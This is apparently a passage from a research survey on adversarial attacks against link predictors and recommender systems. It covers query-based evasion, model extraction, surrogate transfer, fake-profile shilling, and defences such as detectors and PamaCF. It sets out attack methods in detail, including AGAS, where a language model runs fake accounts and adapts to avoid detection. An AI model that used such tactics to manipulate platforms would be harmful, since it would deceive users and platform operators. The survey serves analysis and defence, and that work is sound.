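Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, attack a trained model directly. Their attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters, but can submit a sequence of ten snapshots and read the model's prediction of the eleventh. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

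The program needs a compact description of the current graphs. It starts with eight numbers per node:

F = [four columns of random numbers, 1, Ā·1, Ā²·1, Ā³·1]

Here Ā is the average adjacency matrix of the original snapshots and 1 is a column of ones. Ā·1 gives each node's average degree, and the last two columns roughly count the two- and three-step routes that start at the node. The random numbers help distinguish similar nodes. The program then multiplies each altered snapshot by F and feeds the results in order to an LSTM, a neural network that carries a summary from one step to the next. The final summary describes the whole sequence.

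Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. A policy network reads the summary and outputs four node numbers, which specify one edge to add and one to delete.
2. The attacker makes both changes in all ten snapshots and queries the victim.
3. The reward depends on how far the victim's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the model predicts.
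4. A second network learns to predict the reward of an action, and the policy network learns from these predictions.

One attack program trains on ten sequences at once and pools what it learns, because a single sequence allows too few queries. It can change at most 2% of all possible node pairs, and never more than 1,000. This limit is 751 for Haggle, a network of contacts between 274 people, and 1,000 for the larger Facebook and AS (internet traffic) graphs. The query limit is five times the change limit, or 3,755 to 5,000 per sequence, so the program can learn from up to 50,000 queries across ten sequences.

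Li and colleagues tested their attack on three victim models. DyGCN is a GCN adapted to changing graphs, ASTGCN was originally built to forecast traffic, and HTGN places nodes in a curved space. Li and colleagues report each model's F1 after the attack instead of a success rate. SAC, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning, originally needed millions of queries.

| Victim and graph | Clean | Random | SAC | Full method |
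|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyGCN, Haggle | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| DyGCN, Facebook | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| DyGCN, AS | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.857 |
| ASTGCN, Haggle | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| ASTGCN, Facebook | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| ASTGCN, AS | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.826 | 0.802 |
| HTGN, Haggle | 0.975 | 0.808 | 0.960 | 0.742 |
| HTGN, Facebook | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.849 |
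| HTGN, AS | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.765 |

The full method beat random changes in all nine cases, sometimes narrowly. On Haggle and Facebook, random changes had 52% to 82% of its effect. On AS, the largest graph, they had only 10% to 31%, so learning from queries helped most where a random change was least likely to hit a useful edge. SAC did worse than random changes in six of the nine cases. Li and colleagues found that SAC's description of the graph, a ranking of nodes by degree, barely changed during the attack, and that SAC ended up repeating the same useless edit.

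The attacker in this experiment has two advantages that a real one would probably lack. The reward requires the true eleventh snapshot, which doesn't exist yet when a recommender makes its prediction. An attacker could use the victim's clean prediction as a substitute, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The attacker also edits all ten snapshots, including the oldest.

Because the attack makes the same change in every snapshot, it also doesn't have to choose when to act. Li and colleagues created the Facebook and AS sequences by randomly deleting edges, so only Haggle records how a real network changed over time. Their results show that a few thousand queries can guide an evasion attack, but they provide little evidence about timing. They provide no evidence about transfer between models, because the program was trained on the same model it attacked.

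### How closely a copy can imitate the victim

Training a surrogate on a model's outputs is called model extraction. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same output.

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen et al., 2026) ran eleven extraction attacks against a link predictor on Cora. When the predictor had no protection, fidelity ranged from 73.1% to 97.9% and exceeded 90% for nine of the attacks.

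Only 28.9% of the test pairs were links, so a copy that always answered "no link" would match the true labels 71.1% of the time and agree with an accurate victim about as often. The weakest attack was therefore hardly better than a constant answer. Even a copy with 94% fidelity could miss about a fifth of the links. In 1,000 pairs, 289 would be links, and the copy would disagree with the victim on 60 pairs. If the victim were always right and every disagreement concerned a real link, the copy would miss 60 of the 289 links.

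The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. In tests on node classification, Zhao and colleagues used each of three types of GNN as a surrogate to copy all three. On Cora, the lowest fidelity between mismatched types was 83.3%. On a graph of words from a Wikipedia article about the Roman Empire, a GraphSAGE surrogate (a GNN that samples neighbours) copied a GCN with 82.7% fidelity, compared with 63.1% for a GCN surrogate. On a graph of computer products, however, using GraphSAGE instead of a GCN to copy a GCN reduced fidelity from 75.8% to 45.9%.

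An attacker can also copy a model with few queries. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) reached 91% accuracy on a graph of physics coauthors with 100 queries, where an earlier method needed about 5,000. When the victim had to handle new nodes, their copy used a GNN with random, untrained weights. They grouped the nodes by its output vectors, queried one node from each group, and trained only a small classifier on the answers.

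Podhajski and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants a free substitute for the victim from one who wants a tool for preparing further attacks. A substitute needs to be accurate on ordinary inputs, while a tool for preparing attacks must also respond like the victim when the graph changes. A GNN with random weights has learned nothing about how the victim responds to such changes. It might still be a useful surrogate, because it mixes neighbours' features much as a trained GNN does, but its 91% accuracy doesn't prove that it is.

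### Why a good copy can be a poor surrogate

Suppose a victim model predicts a link when two nodes share at least two neighbours, and a copy has learned to predict one when the product of their degrees is at least 80. If the test pairs that meet the first condition are exactly those that meet the second, the copy has a fidelity of 100%.

Suppose two nodes have ten neighbours each and share three of them. The attacker deletes three edges between one node and its unshared neighbours. The product of the degrees falls from 100 to 70, so the copy no longer predicts a link. The nodes still share three neighbours, so the victim's prediction does not change and the attack fails to transfer.

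Gradients can differ even when scores are almost equal. If f(a) is the victim's score as a function of an edge weight a, the copy

g(a) = f(a) + 0.01 · sin(1000·a)

is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 10. An attacker who follows the slope may pick the wrong edges.

High fidelity would be enough if it also held on the altered graph. If the two models' scores differ by at most ε on both the clean graph G and the altered graph G + D, then the changes that D causes in the two scores differ by at most 2ε. Fidelity on clean test pairs measures agreement only on G. Measuring fidelity on graphs with a few edges already changed would be more useful to an attacker.

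Watermark experiments show that a copied model can agree with the original on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. A watermark is a set of secret inputs to which the owner trains a model to give chosen answers. On the graph of computer products, Zhao and colleagues copied a model with a watermark called RandomWM. The copies had a median fidelity of 85.3%, but they gave the chosen answers only 14.7% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. Adversarial edges differ from secret inputs, but both lie outside the ordinary data on which the copy learned to match the original.

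### An attack through a copied recommender

*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the target model to attack sequential recommenders. The attacker sees only the ranked list the target returns.

To collect training data, the attacker starts with a random item, queries the recommender, adds an item from the returned list to the history and repeats. The copy then learns to reproduce the rankings. Since the list contains no scores, Zhang and colleagues give the item in position j the value αʲ⁻¹ and convert these values into probabilities:

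p(j) = exp(αʲ⁻¹ / τ) / (sum of exp(αⁱ⁻¹ / τ) over all positions i)

They also penalise the copy for putting two neighbouring items in the wrong order. They justify the formula by noting that people pay most attention to the top of a list. However, the copy agreed with the victim most at α = 0.97. With τ = 0.5, that setting gives first place only 1.6 times the weight of tenth place, compared with 6.8 times at α = 0.7. The result suggests that the copy learns more when the weight is spread more evenly over the list.

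The table shows how good the copies' recommendations were on MovieLens-1M and how often they matched the victim's. Recall is the share of users whose actual next film was in the top ten recommendations.

| Model | Victim's recall | Copy's recall | Same first item | Agreement on top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.819 | 0.813 | 60% | 76% |
| SASRec | 0.827 | 0.818 | 57% | 72% |
| BERT4Rec | 0.794 | 0.782 | 41% | 63% |

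The copies recommended almost as well as the originals but often ranked a different item first. Agreement on the first item ranged from 35% to 76% across three datasets.

To promote a target, the attacker adds items to real users' histories. At each step, the attacker uses the copy's gradient to find items that would raise the target's score, favouring those that people often choose together with the target. The attacker then tests the finished history on the victim model and can make limited corrections.

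Closer imitation improved this attack only slightly. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the new method raised agreement between the copy and the victim on the top-ranked item to 41%, compared with 31% and 34% for two earlier methods. Using it in the attack raised the success rate from 81.7% to 83.7%. An attack can evidently succeed more than 80% of the time even when the copy's top-ranked item usually differs from the victim's.

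Part of that success may not depend on the copy's gradients. In the one altered history that Zhang and colleagues print, the target appears twice among eleven added films, and a sequential recommender may respond to that directly. They compare several ways of copying the victim, but do not include a surrogate trained on public histories without queries. That comparison would show how much an attacker gains from querying the victim over transfer alone.

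## When transfer succeeds and when it fails

The main transfer experiments differ too much for their success rates to be compared. The table lists the conditions of each. In the last column, "clean" means the researchers measured the hidden models' performance before the attack, "random" means they tried random changes, and "rule" means they tried a simple rule that needs no surrogate.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Victims | Attacker sees | Victim retrains | Goal | Measure | Comparisons |
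|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA, 2018 | GAE | DeepWalk, node2vec, five similarity indices | Whole graph | Embeddings only | Hide a link | ASR | Clean, random, rule |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepWalk or LINE | Other embeddings, variational GAE | Whole graph and test links | Yes | Disrupt all predictions | AP | Clean |
| Attack on SEAL, 2020 | SEAL | Eight heuristics, WLK | Whole graph | Heuristics don't train | Hide and promote links | AUC | Clean |
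| Tang and colleagues | WRMF | Five recommenders | All interactions | Yes | Promote items | HR@50 | Clean |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | DeepWalk's matrix | DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE, GCN | Whole graph | Yes | Disrupt all predictions | AP | Clean, random |
| Trappolini and colleagues | GNN | Eight heuristics | Whole graph | Heuristics don't train | Promote a link | Lift in score | Clean |
| Zheng and colleagues | Each of five GNNs | The other four | Whole graph and training labels | Yes | Promote a link | ASR | Clean, random |
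| Lee and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues | TGN | JODIE, TGAT, DySAT | Recorded interactions | Yes | Disrupt all predictions | MRR | Clean, random, rule |
| Pu and colleagues | Auto-encoder with attention | DeepWalk, node2vec, GCN | Whole graph | Embeddings, at least | Distort a link's weight | Prediction error | Clean, random, rule |
| Xie and colleagues | WRMF or LightGCN | Four other recommenders | All interactions | Yes | Promote items | HR@20 | Clean, random, rule |

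The table omits attacks that search directly on the victim model, because their success does not depend on transfer. Examples are Li and colleagues' query attack on dynamic graphs and the earlier attack in *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2020).

### A general account of transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the most general explanation of transfer. It studies classifiers of handwritten digits, Android apps and faces rather than graph models, but its reasoning applies to any two models whose losses have gradients.

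Let g_S be the gradient of the surrogate's attack loss with respect to the input, and g_V the gradient of the victim's. If the attacker may move the input by a distance of ε, the best small change on the surrogate is ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖. That change raises the victim's loss by about

ε · ‖g_V‖ · R, where R = (g_S · g_V) / (‖g_S‖ · ‖g_V‖).

The length ‖g_V‖ measures how sensitive the victim is to changes in its input. R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is the share of the white-box effect that carries over to the victim. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, as in a white-box attack, and 0 if they are at right angles. If R is negative, the attack improves the victim's prediction.

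An attack can raise the loss of a sensitive victim model more than that of a better-aligned one. For example, the loss rises by 3ε for a victim with a gradient of length 10 and an alignment of 0.3, but by only 1.8ε for one with a gradient of length 2 and an alignment of 0.9.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may exploit peculiarities of one training set. The loss tends to vary more for complex models, whose parameters have few constraints.

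In their experiments, alignment correlated with transfer for both evasion and poisoning. Simpler surrogates worked better on average for evasion, while the best surrogate for poisoning was usually about as complex as the victim. Some poisoning attacks computed on a surrogate did more damage than white-box attacks on the victim, perhaps because a surrogate with a smoother loss makes good perturbations easier to find. This could also explain why SharpAP did slightly more damage to LightGCN with WRMF as the surrogate than with LightGCN itself.

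The formula holds for small changes, but an edge flip is a large one, which is why IGA had to keep recomputing its gradient. Alignment on the clean graph may not predict much about how well the attacker's tenth edge flip transfers.

### Alignment when the victim has no gradient

Gradient alignment has no direct meaning for a heuristic such as common neighbours, because the heuristic's formula applies only to edges that are either present or absent. Many functions extend the formula to fractional edges, and their gradients can differ. For example, the functions a and a² are equal when the edge weight a is 0 or 1, but their slopes at 0 are 1 and 0, respectively.

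Even the most natural extension, which expresses the number of common neighbours of x and y as the sum of A(x, z) · A(z, y) over all nodes z, can have a misleading gradient. If z has no edge to either x or y, the derivative with respect to each missing edge is zero, although adding both edges creates a common neighbour. An attacker who followed this gradient would overlook every node outside the pair's neighbourhood.

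Demontis and colleagues faced a similar problem with random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient, so they used the forests only as victims. On the digits, attacks computed on other models misled the forests easily. These attacks changed almost every pixel slightly, so they were likely to cross some threshold in every tree. For example, one tree tested whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the Android apps, where the attacker could change only a few features, the forests were much more robust. Edge flips are more like the changes to the apps. They mislead a heuristic only if they include edges that its formula counts.

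A substitute for R should therefore use real flips. For each candidate edge e, let Δ(e) be the change in the target pair's score, in the direction the attacker wants, when someone flips e. An experimenter can compute this for any model that produces scores and then compare the rankings. With a budget of m flips, a natural measure is

C = (sum of Δ_V over the surrogate's top m flips) / (sum of Δ_V over the victim's own top m flips).

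C is 1 if the flips chosen using the surrogate are as good for the attacker as those chosen using the victim. It considers only the top-ranked flips, because most flips in a large graph have no effect on a given pair and an attacker would never choose them. The effects of several flips aren't additive, so for larger budgets the experimenter should recompute Δ after each flip.

In the unlinked pair from the table of heuristics, x has four neighbours, y has five, and they share two. The next table gives the pair's score after different single deletions.

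| Deleted edge | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Resource allocation | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 20 |
| x to the shared neighbour with 10 connections | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 15 |
| x to the shared neighbour with 100 connections | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 15 |
| x to an unshared neighbour | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15 |
| y to an unshared neighbour | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 16 |

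Suppose the attacker may delete one edge and uses resource allocation as the surrogate. The best choice is an edge to the shared neighbour with 10 connections, and no other deletion lowers any of the other three scores further. C is therefore 1 for all three, including preferential attachment. But the preferential-attachment score falls by only a quarter, and it would fall by about 3% if x and y each had 30 neighbours. This fits the attack on SEAL, where preferential attachment mostly survived on the denser graphs. Its low sensitivity may have protected it there even if the attacker chose good edges.

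Transfer is not always symmetric, and in the opposite direction it is much less reliable. Deleting any of x's four edges lowers the preferential attachment score by the same amount. But two of these edges lead to unshared neighbours, and deleting one of those leaves the common neighbours and resource allocation scores unchanged but raises the Jaccard score.

Bojchevski and Günnemann made a similar comparison within a single model, checking their estimated effects of 20,000 flips against the true ones. Extending this comparison to two models would need no new method. Demontis and colleagues also correlated the finished perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the victim, and this correlation rose with gradient alignment. For the neighbour-based heuristics, whose best deletions are easy to find, the equivalent would be to count how many of those deletions the attacker chose. A real attacker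 couldn't calculate either measure without access to the victim's scores, but researchers could, and it would help them distinguish poor alignment from low sensitivity. The measures in the first table can't distinguish the two because they record only the outcome.

### Conditions with controlled evidence

The best-supported condition for successful transfer is that the victim is easy to mislead even without a surrogate. Random changes and simple rules provide a controlled test of this, because they keep the victim and the graph the same and remove only the surrogate. DICE defeated the similarity indices almost as often as IGA did, and random interactions accounted for most of T-SPEAR's damage to dynamic models. In Zheng and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a random pattern flipped most targets on the GAE and its variants.

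Fragility isn't necessary for transfer, because information from the surrogate can also carry over. The same backdoor worked much better than a random pattern on GIC, whichever model the attackers had used to optimise it. Pu and colleagues found a clear advantage over random changes on all their hidden models, and RevAdv beat simple fake profiles on all of Xie and colleagues' recommenders.

Most of the evidence on whether a simple surrogate is better than a complex one comes from Xie and colleagues. They ran five attacks on MovieLens-1M with WRMF as the surrogate and again with LightGCN, keeping the data, victims and budget the same. Without SharpAP, all five attacks did better against LightGCN when LightGCN was the surrogate, and better against WRMF, BPR and SGL when WRMF was the surrogate.

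The results for LightGCN and WRMF favour matching the surrogate to the victim, as Demontis and colleagues recommend for poisoning, but the results for SGL, which builds on LightGCN, favour the simpler surrogate. The differences were only 0.02 to 0.41 percentage points, often smaller than the variation between runs. They are worth taking seriously mainly because they were consistent across the five attacks, although these attacks are too similar to count as five independent tests.

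SharpAP weakened the pattern. Besides reversing the result for LightGCN, it made LightGCN the better surrogate against SGL for two of the five attacks.

WRMF and LightGCN also differ in more than complexity. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm. A cleaner test would vary the number of layers or the regularisation strength in one recommender.

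*Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) comes closer to such a test, but its evidence is indirect because it studies node classification. Before computing an attack, Jain and Dutta shifted the surrogate's weights in a direction that increased its training loss. A moderate shift improved transfer by more than 3%, while a large one made the surrogate inaccurate and the attack worse. The moderate shift may help because it moves the surrogate out of a narrow minimum that the victim may not share. Even two GCNs with the same architecture, trained separately, had losses that differed in their steepest directions. SharpAP also worked best with a moderate change to the surrogate.

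Simple surrogates are not always better for evasion attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured gradient alignment on 1,000 images and found that models trained to resist attacks aligned better with surrogates trained the same way than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. But attacks computed on a surrogate with a particular defence were less effective against ordinary models. If the same applies to graphs, an attacker would gain more from learning how a recommender was trained than from learning its architecture.

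The target item's popularity affects an attack's strength more than its transferability. The next table shows how many percentage points RevAdv added to HR@20 in Xie and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens-1M and how each gain compares with the gain on the surrogate, WRMF.

| Victim | Popular films: gain | Share of WRMF's gain | Unpopular films: gain | Share of WRMF's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
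| WRMF (the surrogate) | 2.36 | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| BPR | 0.84 | 36% | 0.12 | 52% |
| LightGCN | 2.14 | 91% | 0.32 | 139% |
| SGL | 2.93 | 124% | 0.32 | 139% |

Popular films gained about seven to ten times as many points as unpopular ones on every model. But relative to the gain on the surrogate, the attack transferred at least as well for unpopular films. This difference is not robust, since 0.12 points is only about seven users, and with SharpAP the order reversed for BPR. Attacks on unpopular items reach few users on any model, but there is no sign that they are specific to the surrogate.

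### Conditions inferred across experiments

The most natural explanation for transfer is that both models rely on the same local structure. Attacks on SEAL and the GAE misled most heuristics that count shared neighbours or short paths, and fake profiles computed on WRMF worked on ItemCF, which directly uses the overlap between items' users. Edges computed on DeepWalk transferred better than those computed on LINE, which covers only one step. An early attack on GNN node classifiers, from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), also transferred to node embeddings.

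Other results show that shared structure isn't enough for attacks to transfer. Gupta and Chakraborty's attack on DeepWalk's matrix disrupted link prediction only slightly more than random deletions did, and LINE and direct factorisation responded very differently to added edges even though their matrices are related.

None of the link-prediction experiments in the first table varied only the amount of shared structure. The closest recent test is on graph foundation models, which learn from some graphs and then make predictions on others. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* computed two perturbations of the same size on Cora. One was unrestricted, and the other used only the sixteen main directions of the representation that the model shares across graphs. The unrestricted perturbation was more effective on Cora. On PubMed, a very different graph, it succeeded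 6.5% of the time, no better than a random perturbation, while the restricted one succeeded 22.4% of the time.

This comparison supports the idea that an attack transfers when it targets what the two settings have in common, though it may then succeed less often on the surrogate. The evidence is indirect for link prediction, because the attack targets node predictions and the transfer is between datasets. The restricted perturbation also needed a large budget, and at half the size it succeeded only 8% of the time on PubMed.

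Whether retraining protects the victim is also uncertain. Ngo and colleagues' controlled comparison found no protection, but it tested node classification. In link prediction, IGA lost its lead over DICE when the victim was retrained, but that experiment also used a different budget and model. Testing the same edge changes on one GAE, first with its old weights and then after retraining, would settle the question. The evidence does show that retraining alone doesn't prevent transfer, since poisoned profiles, embeddings and dynamic graphs all harmed models trained on them.

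Targets with few neighbours may be easier to attack, since each edge makes up a larger share of their neighbourhood. The only sign of this in transfer is that preferential attachment failed on the sparsest graph in the attack on SEAL, and Waniek and colleagues' results on artificial networks suggest the opposite. Many experiments also give the attacker a larger budget for targets with more neighbours, which may cancel the advantage of attacking low-degree targets.

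The evidence does not suggest that hiding a link transfers better than promoting one. IGA had high success rates when hiding links from heuristics, but much of that success is explained by its large budget. With the same budget for both goals, promoting false links succeeded about twice as often as hiding links against a retrained variational GAE. Sun and colleagues found that adding edges did more damage than deleting them, including on hidden models, although their attack aimed to disrupt predictions in general.

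How success is measured probably matters more than whether the attack aims to promote or hide links. The GAE's lenient threshold makes promoting links easier, whereas a short ranked list makes hiding them easier. A fair comparison would test both goals on the same hidden models with both measures.

The first table does not show how transfer depends on the attacker's knowledge of the graph, because almost every attacker saw all of it. Demontis and colleagues found that surrogates trained on a fifth as much data produced attacks that transferred about as well, but they worked with separate images, and sampling a graph loses more information. An attacker who sees a random 20% of the edges will see both edges to a given shared neighbour only 4% of the time. With half of the data, IndirectAD still affected hidden recommenders, though it reached very few users.

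An attacker who knows one neighbourhood well may do better than one with a sparse sample of the whole graph. *Blackknife* (2026), which attacks graphs with several types of node, trains its surrogate only on a target node and the neighbours the attacker can see. It attacks nodes rather than links, so it too is indirect evidence. But the approach may still suit link prediction, because most link predictors give the greatest weight to the edges near a pair, and on a social network those are often the easiest for an outsider to observe.

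## Defending recommenders whose models are secret

A platform can hide its model, hide its interaction data, and limit how often anyone queries the recommender. Each defense blocks a different step of an attack. Most experiments assume the model is hidden, but the evidence on transfer suggests that this is the weakest of the three defenses.

### What secrecy protects

Hiding the model forces an attacker to use a surrogate or a simple rule. This doesn't always weaken the attack. SharpAP did slightly better against LightGCN with a WRMF surrogate than with a LightGCN one. Secrecy matters more when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim, as T-SPEAR's was for some dynamic models. But it doesn't stop random changes, which could cause most of the damage to those models.

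Hiding the interaction data should help more, because the attacker needs data to train a surrogate. But few experiments test this, and the data is hard to hide. Mao and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have some of it, since Amazon and Steam have released some of their data. Netflix also published anonymised ratings for a competition. Even without such releases, shops display bestsellers and reviews, and the simplest attack on generative recommenders needed only a popular item to place before the target.

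Query limits make it harder to search for an attack by querying the victim model, or to copy the model, but they don't affect an attacker who computes everything on a surrogate. They also can't remove all feedback, because a platform has to show recommendations to its users, and some of those users may be fake. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, an attack designed for this situation. A language model coordinates a group of fake users over several rounds, checks where the target ranks in the lists they receive, and changes its strategy when progress stalls. A platform could slow such an attacker by retraining less often. If it retrains weekly, the attacker has to wait a week to see the effect of each round.

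### What platforms disclose

X has published more about its recommender than most large platforms have. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks. According to X's description of the repository (2026), the feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts found by machine learning, and ranks them with a transformer based on Grok. An update on May 15, 2026 added a pipeline that anyone can run from start to finish, and components for analysing content, handling ads and finding candidate posts. The repository lists three commits, fewer than a four-week schedule would have produced by then.

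A recommender's ranking depends on its trained models as well as its code. When Twitter published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the ranking came from models trained on user behaviour, which the release did not include. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considers the newer code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions showed some preferences directly, such as one for Musk's own posts, whereas a Grok-based model now selects the posts.

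The published code mainly helps an attacker narrow the choice of surrogate. In the experiments on recommenders, matching the surrogate to the victim made attacks only slightly more effective, so this kind of disclosure probably reduces X's security only slightly. However, those experiments used much smaller models than X's, and none attacked X's pipeline.

Evidence on real manipulation is limited. Mao and colleagues mention fake accounts that spread misinformation on Facebook and Twitter, and *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites research on an underground market for fraudulent Twitter accounts. These examples show that people create and sell fake accounts, but not how much the accounts changed recommendations or whether their owners used a surrogate. Simple rules often work nearly as well as a surrogate, so many manipulators may have no reason to train one.

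### Detecting fake profiles

An attacker who has computed a set of profiles still has to register the accounts and get their activity into the training data. Many platforms limit registrations from one device or IP address. A smaller attack needs fewer accounts, but Mao and colleagues stress that it still has to get past bot detection and other checks. Their evaluation does not cover all of those barriers, so a benchmark success rate does not measure how often the attack would succeed on a protected platform.

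Detectors look for traces that fake profiles leave. Early ones calculated a few numbers per user, such as the profile's length and how far its ratings were from each item's average. Another early method used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns of variation in the ratings, then flagged profiles that didn't vary as real ones do. Later detectors used the user-item graph to look for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar neighbours.

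*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) combines the graph with the text of reviews and the time of each action. Its detector is a graph neural network with separate node types for users, items and reviews. A small recurrent network also processes the gaps between a user's actions, because fake accounts often act in bursts. The detector reached a mean F1 of 0.870 across five kinds of attack and four datasets. Against fake users generated by a language model, its F1 was 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector.

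Swarup and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 4.5% for these fake users. If that is the share of honest users flagged, it could still be a serious problem. At the lowest attack rate they tested, 5 fake users per 1,000 honest ones, a 4.5% false-alarm rate would flag 45 honest users. Even if the detector caught all five fakes, its F1 would be only 0.18. With 50 fakes, it would be at most 0.69. The reported F1 of 0.825 therefore implies that the false-alarm rate was usually far lower or is defined differently.

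Large platforms need detectors with a very low false-positive rate. Suppose a platform has a million honest users and an attacker controls 500 accounts, the 0.05% that Mao and colleagues tested. A detector that wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand would flag 1,000 honest people, twice the number of fake accounts. Deleting all flagged accounts would be hard to justify, but asking their owners for further verification might not be.

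New users are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they have short profiles and histories and may rate several things in their first few minutes. Swarup and colleagues removed users with fewer than five interactions before their test, so it can't show how often TH-GNN flags new users.

Attackers can also adapt to detection. In IndirectAD, every fake profile contains both the trigger and the target, which is an obvious pattern. Mao and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which only some profiles contain both, and it kept part of the effect. AGAS goes further by estimating how suspicious the whole campaign looks. It averages five numbers between 0 and 1:

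- the share of the fake users' actions that the platform dropped
- how much the platform seems to discount the actions it accepted
- the share of actions on the target that barely improved its rank
- how many rounds in a row have shown signs of suppression
- the largest overlap between the items that two fake users rated in the same round

When the score is high, some accounts stop promoting the target and either rate ordinary items or do nothing for a while. Nguyen and colleagues report that AGAS promoted targets better than earlier attacks and weakened representative detectors. A platform can make the first two numbers hard to estimate by accepting every click and silently ignoring the suspicious ones. The attacker would then have to rely mostly on the target's rank, which also changes for other reasons.

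### Training on data that may contain fake users

A platform that can't confidently identify fake users can give suspected ones less weight instead of deleting them. GraphRfi, for example, estimates which users are fake and reduces their influence during training. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and then reduces suspected users' influence in the same way. This harms an honest user who is wrongly suspected less than deletion would, but the user's tastes still count for less in the model.

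Adversarial training does not try to identify anyone. The recommender learns to make good recommendations even when someone shifts its user and item vectors slightly. If Θ stands for all the vectors and L is the usual training loss, the new loss is

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ),

where Δ is the change, up to a size of ε, that raises L the most, and λ is the weight of the second term. Fake profiles work by moving vectors during training, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to manipulate. SharpAP uses the same idea for the opposite purpose, since it looks for profiles that keep working when the surrogate's vectors shift.

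The standard version, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), uses the same ε for everyone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, introduced PamaCF, which sets a separate limit for each user:

ε(u) = ρ · σ((‖u‖ − m) / m)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the user's vector, m is the average length, ρ is a constant and σ is the same function as in the GAE's score. A user with a vector of average length gets a limit of 0.5ρ, and one whose vector is twice as long gets 0.73ρ.

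They tested the defences on matrix factorisation, with fake profiles from RevAdv and other attacks. The next table gives the results for RevAdv. Recall is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20, measured on clean data. The target hit ratio is the share of users who see a given target in their top 50 after the attack. Without an attack, this ratio was zero.

| Defence | Gowalla: recall (%) | Target hit ratio (%) | Yelp: recall (%) | Target hit ratio (%) |
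|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35 | 0.246 | 3.76 | 0.153 |
| StDenoise | 10.48 | 0.355 | 3.41 | 0.331 |
| GraphRfi | 10.43 | 0.206 | 3.73 | 0.129 |
| APR | 13.06 | 0.261 | 4.09 | 0.098 |
| PamaCF | 13.48 | 0.079 | 4.18 | 0.045 |

PamaCF removed about 70% of the attack's effect on both datasets and made the recommendations more accurate. GraphRfi removed only about 16%, and its recall on Gowalla was lower than with no defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to detectors mistaking honest users for fakes. StDenoise, which filters out individual interactions that look like noise, made the attack more effective. This may be because honest users behave less consistently than optimised profiles, so a noise filter may remove more of the honest data.

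The average recall doesn't show how PamaCF treats new users. They have few interactions, so they may have shorter vectors than other users, and PamaCF would then give them smaller perturbations. That could leave them less protected, but someone would have to measure it.

Defences that prune or down-weight edges in GNNs rely on a similar assumption about what suspicious data looks like. GNNGuard, for example, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. It did well against the attacks on existing edges that Ngo and colleagues tested. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) tested GNNGuard against HAOGIA, an attack that injects nodes designed to resemble their neighbours and so avoids the dissimilarity that GNNGuard relies on. With 50 injected nodes on the citation network Cora-ML, GNNGuard classified 74.5% of nodes correctly, compared with 76.4% for an undefended GCN. These results are for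 node classification. In link prediction, there is the additional problem that a real link may look suspicious because the two people share no neighbours, as is the case for every newcomer's first link.

### How much of SharpAP's effect remains

Xie and colleagues tested SharpAP against three defences on MovieLens-1M: PCA, PamaCF and adversarial poisoning training (APT), which adds the defender's own fake users to the training data to make the model more robust. On LightGCN, SharpAP's HR@10 was 0.0259 without a defence. It fell to 0.0241 with PCA, 0.0216 with PamaCF and 0.0253 with APT.

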